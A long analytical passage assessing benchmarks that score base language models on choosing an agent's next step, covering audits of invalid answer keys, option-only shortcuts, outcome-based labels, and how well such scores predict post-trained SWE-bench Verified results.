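Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of APTBench's software questions. They developed a rubric with help from AI agents and applied it with review software. The software checked whether the option marked correct answers the question and whether any other option is also correct, running code and inspecting the project where necessary. It classed 727 questions (43.2%) as invalid, meaning that the question as shown doesn't support the marked option as the only right answer.

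In one of the invalid questions, a user asks how a dataset called SceneNN was processed for a project, and the option marked correct is to reinstall a software library. In another, options A and C both read "I need to run the script again", but only A counts as correct, so a model that selects this step has no basis for choosing A over C.

These two examples are hard to dispute, but the overall figure is less certain. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with human reviewers, and they don't separate questions where the marked option is wrong from questions where another option is also correct. They also had a reason to look for faults, since the audit supports the case for their own questions.

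Automated reviewers of question quality make mistakes. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 23 language models apply a 19-rule rubric that teachers use, including a rule that a question must have one right answer. On questions from AI benchmarks, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, while a reviewer that never found a flaw would have agreed 74% of the time. Yu and colleagues' reviewer could run code, which should have made it more accurate, but the true share of invalid questions could still be well above or below 43%.

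The audit also leaves out the questions about installation plans, the questions about bug locations, and all the research questions, including the 1,031 about the next research step. The only next-step questions it covers are the 243 about fixing bugs, and it found a third of those invalid.

### How invalid questions change a score

Let q be the share of invalid questions and g the probability that a model picks the key on one of them. A model that gets every valid question right then scores

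S = (1 − q) + qg.

With q = 0.432 and four options, a perfect model that picks the key on a quarter of the invalid questions scores about 68%. The right value of g depends on the defect. If the key is plainly wrong, the model never picks it and scores 57%. If the key and one other option are equally good, the model picks the key half the time and scores 78%.

The table shows the formula's result for each question type, assuming four options and g = 1/4. The last column gives the highest score among the 14 base models that Qin and colleagues tested.

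| Question type | Questions | Judged invalid | Share invalid | Perfect model's score | Highest actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of fix | 232 | 63 | 27.2% | 79.6% | 65.95% |
| Next step in fixing a bug | 243 | 81 | 33.3% | 75.0% | 60.91% |
| Choice of test | 1,060 | 450 | 42.5% | 68.2% | 29.15% |
| Installation error | 147 | 133 | 90.5% | 32.1% | 85.71% |

Bad keys can't be the main reason every model scores near chance on choosing a test. Even a model that never picked the key on an invalid question could score 57.5% by getting all the valid ones right. The missing project code is a better explanation.

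The installation errors show the opposite pattern, with a top score far above the formula's maximum. Kimi K2 picked the key on 126 of these 147 questions. Only 14 of the questions are valid, so it must have picked the key on at least 112 of the 133 invalid ones, or 84%. The audit may have been too strict here. The models may also be able to find the key even when it isn't a good answer, because the distractors are copies of it with damage, such as a missing step, that makes them look worse.

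This matters when we compare models. Suppose two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on the valid questions and pick the key at rates g₁ and g₂ on the invalid ones. The gap between their scores is

(1 − q)(a₁ − a₂) + q(g₁ − g₂).

If g₁ = g₂, invalid questions shrink the gap between the two models' scores but don't change their order. For installation errors, where q is 0.905, the ranking depends almost entirely on how often each model picks keys that failed the audit.

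### Finding the key without the question

Even when the option marked correct is right, the options alone can also give it away. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Artifacts or Abduction* by removing the questions from three ordinary benchmarks and leaving only the lettered options. They removed the questions from the demonstrations in the prompt too. They ran four open models, including Llama 2 70B, on each benchmark, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The largest gain was 33 points, when Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage. HellaSwag was the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the correct options and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of the options may have revealed the answer.

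Further experiments narrowed down how the models did it:

- **Memory.** The team showed the question with blank options or four copies of the key, so that only a model that remembered the letter could answer. Scores stayed close to the baseline.
- **Single options.** The models judged each option as true or false without seeing the others. On two of the benchmarks they did worse this way than with all the options in view, so they had probably been comparing options.
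- **Guessing the question.** Llama 2 wrote a question that would fit the options and then answered it. In 43 science items this led to the key and the invented question had an answer among the options. In 42% of those, the invented question meant the same as the original.

*BenchMarker* counts a shortcut as harmful only if models find the option marked correct from the options alone and also guess the missing question wrongly. The second condition is there because a model that works out the question has done something close to what the test requires.

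Distractors written by language models are especially likely to cause problems. They lowered scores on MMLU-Pro as intended, but *BenchMarker* found that some were implausible and others were also correct answers. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that distractors from different language models resemble one another and mostly differ from those that people write, so a correct option from another source may stand out.

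In APTBench's installation plans and report outlines, the option marked correct may be the one most like the others. Suppose a question has a correct plan and six wrong ones, each made by a different single edit. The correct plan is one edit from each wrong plan, for a total of six. A wrong plan is one edit from the correct plan and two from each of the other five, for a total of 11. Picking the option with the smallest total would therefore find the correct plan.

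The example question about the Abkhazian president has a similar leak. Three of its six options, C, D and F, share the plan of searching for Badra Gunba's education, which suggests that the key is among them. C then searches for a different person, and F uses a parameter name that the tool definitions don't allow. That leaves D, the key, which can be found without the query or the search results. The distractors in this example are invented, so someone would have to score models on APTBench with the runs and queries removed to see how often this works on the real questions.

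### Keys that pass the tests

Yu and colleagues' patch questions use a project's tests, rather than a language model's judgement, to check the answer. At the decisive step, the tests pass for the first time after the option marked correct and still fail after each distractor.

Running tests uses the most resources, so the team finds the decisive step by repeated halving. For a run with 16 code changes, they first check that the tests pass after the last one. Then they test the code after change 8. If the tests fail there, the decisive step comes later, and if they pass, it is change 8 or earlier. Four such checks find the step, for a total of five test runs, whereas checking every change could take 16.

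The search assumes that once the tests pass, they keep passing. Suppose a run has eight changes, and the tests pass after change 2, fail again after change 3 and pass for good after change 7. The search would return change 7, not change 2. The question would still be sound, because the tests fail just before the key and pass just after it.

Yu and colleagues also controlled for option length. The correct option is the longest in exactly a quarter of the 756 DeepSWE questions, the second longest in another quarter, and so on, so always picking the longest scores 25%. But the correct options come from runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, while the distractors come from seven other models, several of them smaller. A model might therefore find the correct option by recognising a stronger programmer's style. Yu and colleagues report no test with the options alone. Picking the most predictable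 patch scored barely above chance on the DeepSWE questions, which rules out one simple version of this shortcut.

The tests themselves can be wrong or too narrow, but the method's main drawback is that it asks a model to choose the edit that finishes the job immediately rather than a good next step. Suppose the date-parsing bug occurs in two functions. Adding the missing check to only one would leave the tests failing, so that edit could serve as a distractor, yet a careful agent might well fix one function and then the other. Yu and colleagues argue that rewarding agreement with earlier steps mostly measures imitation of the agent that produced the run. Their objection is fair for a step that could have gone several ways, but much less so for finding the faulty file, which any fix requires.

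### Choices judged by their outcome

The answers marked correct in Taste-Bench come from what happened later in real runs. Pan and colleagues use "taste" to mean the ability to make good decisions in a long task before the results are visible. Each of the 502 questions gives the task, the agent's run up to a decision point, and two directions the agent could take. Of these questions, 390 are about software engineering and 112 are about AI research.

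The forks come from two situations. In a parallel fork, two attempts at the same task go different ways, and one ends better than the other. In a detour, a single agent takes one direction, hits a failure and recovers by taking another. In both cases, the direction that worked is marked as the correct option.

One parallel fork concerns the login settings of the chat program Element Web. The agent has to pass on a block of settings from a server, either by copying five named fields or by assigning the whole block. The attempt that copied the fields passed the hidden tests, while the attempt that assigned the block failed because the block also contained a status marker and an error field. The agent could in principle have known which choice was better, but the result depended on a small detail of the tests.

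GPT-5.6 Sol read the recorded runs and proposed 4,657 forks, and 1,809 of them met the team's written requirements. Four other language models then acted as judges in two rounds:

1. Each judge saw only the two directions. If all four picked the key, the team discarded the question as trivial, which left 729.
2. Each judge saw the whole record, including how both directions turned out. The team kept a question only if all four agreed with its label, which left 502.

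In the first round, the judges picked the key from the options alone on 76% to 86% of the proposed parallel engineering questions, even though the instructions required neutral, parallel wording. On the questions the team kept, they scored between 35% and 64%. This drop is partly automatic, because the team had removed questions that these same judges found easy, though it kept those that three of the four could guess.

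Filtering this way also makes the test harder than a random sample of decisions would be, because it removes many decisions where the obvious choice was right and keeps those where it was wrong. Low scores on Taste-Bench therefore don't mean that models make most of an agent's decisions badly.

### How far to trust the outcomes

The agent's luck and skill after the fork can also decide which direction wins. Suppose a good direction leads to success 70% of the time and a worse one 40%. Among pairs of attempts where exactly one succeeds, the good direction wins in

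0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 78%

of cases. In the other 22%, the label points to the worse direction. Pan and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring evidence that the decision caused the outcome. But the judges in the second round could see which attempt had passed, so their agreement says more about what happened than about why.

In a detour, the agent has already learned from a failure when it takes the direction that works, so that direction might not have worked if the agent had tried it first.

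Two people each reviewed a sample of 100 questions, including 30 that the judges had rejected. They read how each option turned out and said which decision had been better. Their answers matched the label in 170 of 172 cases, or 98.8%. That figure leaves out 28 of the 200 judgements, in which the reviewer saw no meaningful difference or didn't think the choice explained the outcome. Counting those as failures to confirm the label lowers the rate to 85%. The results aren't reported separately for accepted and rejected questions, so the rate for the released benchmark could be higher. The check shows that the labels fit the outcomes, but because the reviewers had already seen those outcomes, it doesn't show that anyone could have picked the better option beforehand.

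An experiment with advice gives better evidence that the labels matter. An agent built on Qwen3.6-27B solved 14.6% of 41 software tasks without notes and 39.0% with notes recommending the direction marked correct at each fork. The forks came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so the notes revealed part of the solution. The notes also included an instruction to run tests before submitting, which may account for some of the gain.

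### What models score on Taste-Bench

Pan and colleagues tested 14 models, all post-trained. Under the strict two-order rule, random guessing scores 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. Both may have had a slight advantage, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and GPT-5.5 produced some of the engineering runs.

Scores fall steeply when the evidence for the right choice comes later. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by how much of the future an observer would need to see to identify that choice, and it had access to the correct answers while sorting.

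| What justifies the right choice | Questions | Average score of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the run | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several hints already in the run | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first result after the fork | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or more work after the fork | 69 | 21.0% |

Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that models are poor at predicting later work. For the last group, I think it is just as likely that the answer can't be known at the fork. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest also made little difference, changing GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score by −0.2 points and that of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2. If a question depends on a result that doesn't exist yet, even a perfect judge of V(h, a) could get it wrong. The first two groups are a fairer test of judgement because the evidence is already in the run.

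Across 11 of the models, Taste-Bench scores correlated at 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified. The team excluded three models that often gave unreadable answers. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.89. For the engineering questions alone, the correlation was 0.37, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.79. Both correlations are between two abilities of the same finished models, so they aren't evidence that such questions can predict a base model's abilities after further training.

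The questions could probably be adapted for base models by adding demonstrations and comparing the probabilities of the two answer letters. The results might not carry over, though, because a base model might fail due to the length of the prompt rather than poor judgement.

### Steps that no test rewards

Reading a file, reproducing a crash or checking a second source can be the best next step without making any test pass. APTBench includes many such steps, but the evidence that they are best is weak. The patch questions leave them out. Taste-Bench includes them only where the choice visibly changed the outcome, so it leaves out a step that saves an hour without changing the final result.

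Yu and colleagues also have a test with no fixed answer key. The base model takes over a recorded run just before the decisive step and writes up to three steps, and any patch that passes the tests counts as correct. A fix that differs from the recorded one can therefore earn credit, but the model takes over so late in the run that it has little exploring left to do.

For earlier steps, a test builder could estimate V(h, a) directly by having a capable agent continue several times from each option. With 20 continuations per option, a six-option question would need 120 runs. The standard error of a success rate near 50% would still be about 11 points, so only a gap of roughly 30 points between two options would be convincing. The builder could instead test only the key and the distractor that strong models pick most often, which takes 40 runs and concentrates the effort on the questions where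 the key is most likely to be wrong.

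## Do the scores predict how good an agent the model becomes?

To measure how well next-step questions predict agent performance (their predictive validity), researchers usually score a group of base models on the questions and compare the results with the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. So far, the two sets of scores agree well enough to separate weak base models from strong ones. They agree much less among models of similar strength, which are often the ones a developer needs help comparing.

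### APTBench against ordinary benchmarks

Qin and colleagues first checked whether ordinary tests predict agent ability. For up to 12 models, they compared published scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and EvalPlus (short programs) with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing). Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 had SWE-bench Verified scores spanning 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet all three scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified. When the team added two more ordinary tests and three more agent benchmarks, most of the correlations between test and agent scores were negative.

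APTBench's software and research averages both had a much stronger, positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified. But this comparison leaves out at least four models from the first, including Qwen3-235B and LongCat-Flash, because they have no public base version to test. Their absence could explain some of the improvement. The correlation also rose when the team removed the questions with the longest prompts, and a choice made after seeing the results tends to make a test look better than it is.

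Better evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, whose critical audit gave them no reason to favour APTBench. They ran it on ten base models, eight of which came out after the benchmark did. The rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.879 for the software average and 0.903 for the research average. Individual question types varied far more:

| APTBench questions | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
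|---|---|
| Short research answer, Chinese (ROUGE) | 0.988 |
| Citation, Chinese | 0.927 |
| Next research step, Chinese | 0.855 |
| Next research step, English | 0.842 |
| Next step in fixing a bug | 0.806 |
| Installation error | 0.770 |
| Report outline | 0.491 |
| Bug location | 0.377 |
| Choice of test | 0.316 |
| Next command in fixing a bug | 0.232 |

The questions about bug locations and tests predict poorly, probably because most models score near chance on them. The best predictor of success at fixing Python bugs is a test of reading search results in Chinese, which is harder to explain. With 19 separate scores in the comparison, the top result is partly luck. But even the questions about installation errors predict fairly well, although the audit rejected nine in ten of them. A question can evidently help rank models without measuring the skill its name suggests, as long as generally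 stronger models tend to get it right.

### Two rival measures

Yu and colleagues compared their patch questions with two other measures built from the same recorded runs. All three start at the decisive step, where the project's tests pass for the first time.

The first alternative measure is the model's bits per byte on the recorded action at that step. On one set of runs, Nemotron-Nano averaged 0.149 bits per byte and Nemotron-Super 0.100. For a 500-byte action, that is 74.5 and 50 bits, so Nemotron-Super would give the action about 24 million times the probability that Nemotron-Nano would. This can be measured with one pass per run, without executing any tests. Averaging over every step in the run instead lowered the rank correlation from 0.964 to 0.915, because two pairs of models swapped ranks.

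The other competing method has the base model take over the run at that point and try to finish the fix. Yu and colleagues did this 32 times from each of 120 points in DeepSWE runs and measured the share of points from which at least one attempt succeeded, a version of pass@32. This takes 3,840 attempts per model, while the patch questions take 3,024 prompts and don't require running any code.

The table gives each measure's rank correlation with two agent benchmarks. The first three rows use DeepSWE runs, and the model can reason before answering the patch questions. The last four rows are ordinary programming tests. In RepoBench, the model predicts the next line of code in a larger project, and in CRUXEval-O, it predicts what a short program will output. The approximate 95% intervals are not from the study.

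| Measure on the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Approximate 95% interval | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive action, bits per byte | 0.964 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.833 |
| Continuing from the decisive step, pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.930 |
| Patch questions | 0.867 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.796 |
| RepoBench | 0.830 | 0.42 to 0.96 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O | 0.758 | 0.25 to 0.94 | 0.523 |
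| MBPP (short programs) | 0.091 | −0.57 to 0.68 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −0.394 | −0.82 to 0.31 | −0.571 |

The multiple-choice format ranked last of the three, and APTBench's averages predicted SWE-bench Verified about as well as the more carefully built patch questions did. The order was the same on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, with 0.976 for bits per byte, 0.945 for pass@32 and 0.927 for the patch questions.

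The ten models score close together on tests of writing short programs, between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP, so small differences in prompt or training data can reorder them. HumanEval's negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that writing good short programs makes a model a worse agent.

### What ten models can establish

If dᵢ is the difference between a model's rank on the test and its rank on the later benchmark, the rank correlation for n models without ties is

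ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The next table gives the results for the ten models, in order of their post-trained scores.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified after post-training | Patch questions | Rank on patch questions | Continuing from the decisive step, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6% | 50.3% | 2 | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 44.2% | 4 | 40.0% |
| Hy3 | 78.0% | 50.8% | 1 | 26.7% |
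| Kimi K2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 6 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 70.7% | 46.1% | 3 | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 69.2% | 38.8% | 7 | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-Super | 60.5% | 41.2% | 5 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.6% | 35.6% | 8 | 10.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 52.0% | 34.8% | 9 | 10.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 38.8% | 28.7% | 10 | 2.5% |

For the patch questions, the squared differences in rank add up to 22, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 132/990 = 0.867. For a rough 95% interval, we can convert this to z = artanh(0.867) = 1.32, add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3) = 0.74, and convert back. The interval runs from about 0.5, a moderate relationship, to 0.97, a nearly perfect one. Even this is too narrow, because the method assumes ten independent models, while three of these come from NVIDIA and two from DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues give no intervals and describe all their correlations as indicative only.

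Ten models make 45 pairs, and the patch questions rank 39 of them correctly. Three of the six mistakes are between models whose final scores are within 3 points of each other, so they would matter little to a developer. The other three involve larger gaps. For example, someone who chose Nemotron-Super over Kimi K2 because of its patch score would have ended up with an agent whose solve rate is 10.8 points lower. Continuing from the decisive step misorders only two pairs, both with final gaps of about 2 points or less, and ties two more.

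Much of the correlation comes from how widely the models differ. Among the six that scored above 69% after post-training, the rank correlation falls to 0.60 for the patch questions and 0.79 for pass@32. A developer comparing two data mixtures for one model may see even smaller differences.

Model size could explain part of the agreement too. The published parameter counts for five of the ten models are 26 billion for Gemma, 35 billion for Qwen, 106 billion for GLM-4.5-Air, 550 billion for Nemotron-Ultra and about a trillion for Kimi K2. Ranking these five by size alone gives a correlation of 0.90 with their SWE-bench Verified scores. Five models are weak evidence, but a test is worth running only if it adds to what the developer already knows, and Yu and colleagues don't compare their measures with size.

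The correlation also depends on the source of the questions. When the team built patch questions from SWE-Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, the correlation over the same ten models was only 0.61. Bits per byte still had a correlation of 0.96 on those runs.

### Different laboratories, different training

The post-trained scores are noisy because each laboratory uses its own training recipe and often its own harness. Yu and colleagues use published scores where they can, including 69.2% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. In the ASAP study, that model scored 49.40% on the same benchmark. Using this figure instead would lower the correlation for pass@32 from 0.951 to 0.84 but barely change the correlation for the patch questions. Taking only Qwen's score from a different harness would be an unfair comparison, but the published scores may already come from different harnesses.

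Agent benchmarks also rank models differently from one another. The rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, calculated from the ten models' published scores, is about 0.83. Kimi K2 comes fourth on one and eighth on the other, so a base-model test can't match both rankings perfectly.

Differences in post-training could also inflate a correlation between test scores and agent performance. A laboratory with more money and better engineers probably does both pretraining and post-training well. Its base models would then score high and its agents would perform well, even if the base model's judgement contributed little to the agent's success.

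To remove this problem, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models in the same way, on the same internal data, for 1,000 steps and 16.8 billion tokens. They then tested all three in one harness. The probes in this table use SWE-Pro runs:

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified after the shared fine-tuning | Patch questions | Decisive action, bits per byte | Continuing from the decisive step, pass@32 |
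|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano | 28.5% | 33.4% | 0.149 | 13.1% |
| Nemotron-Super | 53.1% | 34.4% | 0.100 | 34.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2% | 36.2% | 0.092 | 46.9% |

Every measure ranks the models correctly, but a random ordering would have a one-in-six chance of doing the same. The best and worst models differ by less than 3 points on the patch questions, but later differ by nearly 33. Even with 756 questions, as in the DeepSWE set, the standard error of a 2.8-point gap would be about 2.5 points if we treat the two scores as independent. With questions built from DeepSWE runs, however, the patch questions wrongly ranked Nemotron-Super above Qwen, and bits per byte also misordered one pair. Only pass@32 ranked the models correctly with all three sources of runs.

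The four-model fine-tuning check in the ASAP study was similarly inconclusive.

### Recognising a good step and producing one

In the multiple-choice version of the date-parsing bug, the model only has to pick checking for an empty string over deleting the test. As an agent, it would have to come up with the check itself, put it in the right place and write code that runs. Conversely, a model might write a good fix of its own but fail to spot the one wrong character in someone else's patch.

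Across the ten base models, the patch questions and pass@32 from the decisive step give similar rankings, with a correlation of about 0.88. But they differ on some pairs. Hy3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are almost level at choosing patches, at 50.8% and 50.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixes the bug from 45.8% of the starting points and Hy3 from only 26.7%. After post-training, the two finish within 3 points of each other, so the patch questions were the better guide to their final gap. For Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, pass@32 was the better guide. Nemotron-Ultra chose patches slightly better, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote far more working ones and became the better agent by 8 points.

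Some of the shortfall in production may have nothing to do with programming, because a base model continuing a run still has to write readable tool calls. A model like Hy3 may therefore have been able to produce more than its score suggests. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by John Hewitt and colleagues that pre-trained models rank a response that matches the instruction far above one that doesn't, even when they write poor text themselves.

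RuDE, the method in Li and colleagues' study, is the most direct test of whether a base model's ability to recognize good answers predicts how well it produces them after post-training, though it covers written answers rather than agent runs. A language model writes an answer that meets every point of a marking scheme for, say, a medical question. It then writes a second answer of about the same length that violates one to five chosen points and meets the rest. The base model must pick the better answer. Across 16 base models and four kinds of task, RuDE scores correlated above 0.90 with the results of the post-trained versions. The correlation for complex instructions was 0.91.

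The lowest scores on RuDE are below chance. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B averages 41.4% and Gemma3-4B 45.4% over thousands of easier pairs. Those models either prefer the worse answer or often give no readable choice. The second seems more likely, because the evaluators present the answers as A and B and let the model write up to 8,192 tokens. If so, RuDE partly measures whether a base model can follow a format, and part of the correlation may reflect how much instruction data the model saw in pre-training.

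Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen models on medical questions for 200 steps, including the small model that overtook a larger one. The models' final order, with Qwen2.5-14B first, matched the order of their RuDE scores. As with the three-model coding check, a random ordering would have had a one-in-six chance of matching. In their studies of next-step questions, neither Qin and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues ran a comparable reinforcement-learning experiment.

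### Predicting from 100 ordinary questions

APTBench's case rests on ordinary tests being poor predictors of agent ability. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found that a small selection of ordinary questions can do quite well. Their pool held nearly 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and tests of planning and image understanding. For each of four agent benchmarks, they chose 100 questions in roughly this way:

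1. For every question, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' results on it and their scores on the agent benchmark.
2. They picked some questions by this correlation alone. They picked others by multiplying it by a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns in all the results.
3. They fitted a regression that turns a model's results on the chosen questions into a predicted agent score.

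They tested the method on 14 post-trained models, predicting each model's score after choosing the questions and fitting the regression using only the other 13.

| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research and tool use) | 5.77 points | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 points | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 points | 0.89 | 85.4% |
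| SWT-Bench (writing tests) | 5.12 points | 0.89 | 90.1% |

The 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified may be lower than the 0.867 for the patch questions because the two studies used different models. The models in PACE were all recent and strong, so their scores were probably closer together, which makes ranking harder. The small average error also suggests this, since it is easy to be only 2 points off when most models score alike.

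With only 13 models and tens of thousands of candidate questions, many questions will match the agent scores by chance. The strict leave-one-out test partly guards against this, but the result is still sensitive to how the regression is fitted. When Song and colleagues fitted it to the agent scores without repeatedly resampling the agent tasks, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified dropped from 0.67 to 0.39.

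Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified, 65 test image understanding, even though that benchmark involves no images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate strong models most sharply, whereas nearly all of the models can already handle ordinary coding questions. Like the Chinese reading questions in APTBench, they show that questions can predict performance on a task well without resembling it.

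PACE tests finished models, so its results are not direct evidence about base models. Adapting it would require a set of base models whose post-trained scores are already known, and Song and colleagues warn that predictions may get worse for models unlike those in the set. Developers want to evaluate models with new data mixtures or architectures, and these models are likely to differ from those in the set.

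### When the score guides training

All of these correlations come from models that already existed, so they don't show what will happen if a developer changes the training data to raise the score. Training a model to imitate the style of agent runs might make the recorded action more probable, or the correct option easier to pick, without making the model any better at fixing bugs.

Developers already use such scores during training. *IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026) describes a 320-billion-parameter model whose developers measured bits per byte on held-out agent runs throughout pre-training and mid-training. They also tested separate "atomic abilities" and used the results to decide what data to add. Their mid-training data included agent runs from a collection of more than a million automatically built coding tasks. If the held-out runs came from similar agents and tasks, some of the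 fall in bits per byte would come from the model learning how those agents write.

*Youtu-LLM*, from a laboratory that helped build APTBench, is a clearer case. The team trained the model on 200 billion tokens of agent-style runs, including 70 billion about code and 60 billion about web research. These runs made up about 60% of the data in the last stage of pre-training. The team then scored the base model on a version of APTBench with added sections for maths and tool use.

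| Section of the extended APTBench | Qwen3-1.7B | Youtu-LLM 2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25.1 | 37.9 | 41.9 |
| Deep research | 28.5 | 38.6 | 40.5 |
| Maths | 59.9 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| Tools | 56.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

The maths section has an unusually specific overlap with the training data. To generate maths runs for training, the team divided mathematical reasoning into 11 atomic abilities and had an agent identify which ones each problem needed. In the section's 1,448 planning questions, the base model must choose the most important atomic ability for a problem from a list of five. A model trained on over a million such runs would have a clear advantage over Qwen, however good or bad it was at maths.

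Still, the Youtu model's gains aren't limited to APTBench. It also beats the larger Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro (48.4 to 46.1) and HumanEval (64.6 to 57.6), and its developers report that the post-trained version outperforms models of similar size on agent tasks. Training on agent runs probably did improve the model, but it is unclear how much of the rise on APTBench corresponds to that improvement.

In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this problem "training on the test task". It occurs when a developer includes tasks similar to the test in the training data, which is often sensible, rather than the test questions themselves. They studied more than 50 base models and found that newer ones beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K with the same training compute. After they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, most of that advantage disappeared. Apparent jumps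 in ability at a certain model size also faded. In a 2025 follow-up, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt prepared models in the same way for a wider range of benchmarks, and the rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much better.

The same remedy for next-step questions would be to fine-tune every base model on a few thousand questions from separate tasks before the test. A model that scored low only because it had seen less of the format would catch up, while one with weaker judgement should stay behind. Fine-tuning would also remove most of the problems with answer letters, but it takes more compute than testing the base model as it is.

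A developer can also check whether a rise in the score carries over to something the training didn't target. If a new data mixture raises a model's score on the patch questions but not its success in continuing from the decisive step, the model has probably only got better at answering those questions. Cursor's comparison of different amounts of extra pre-training on code comes closest to a direct experiment, but it covered one small model and measured likelihood, not multiple-choice accuracy.
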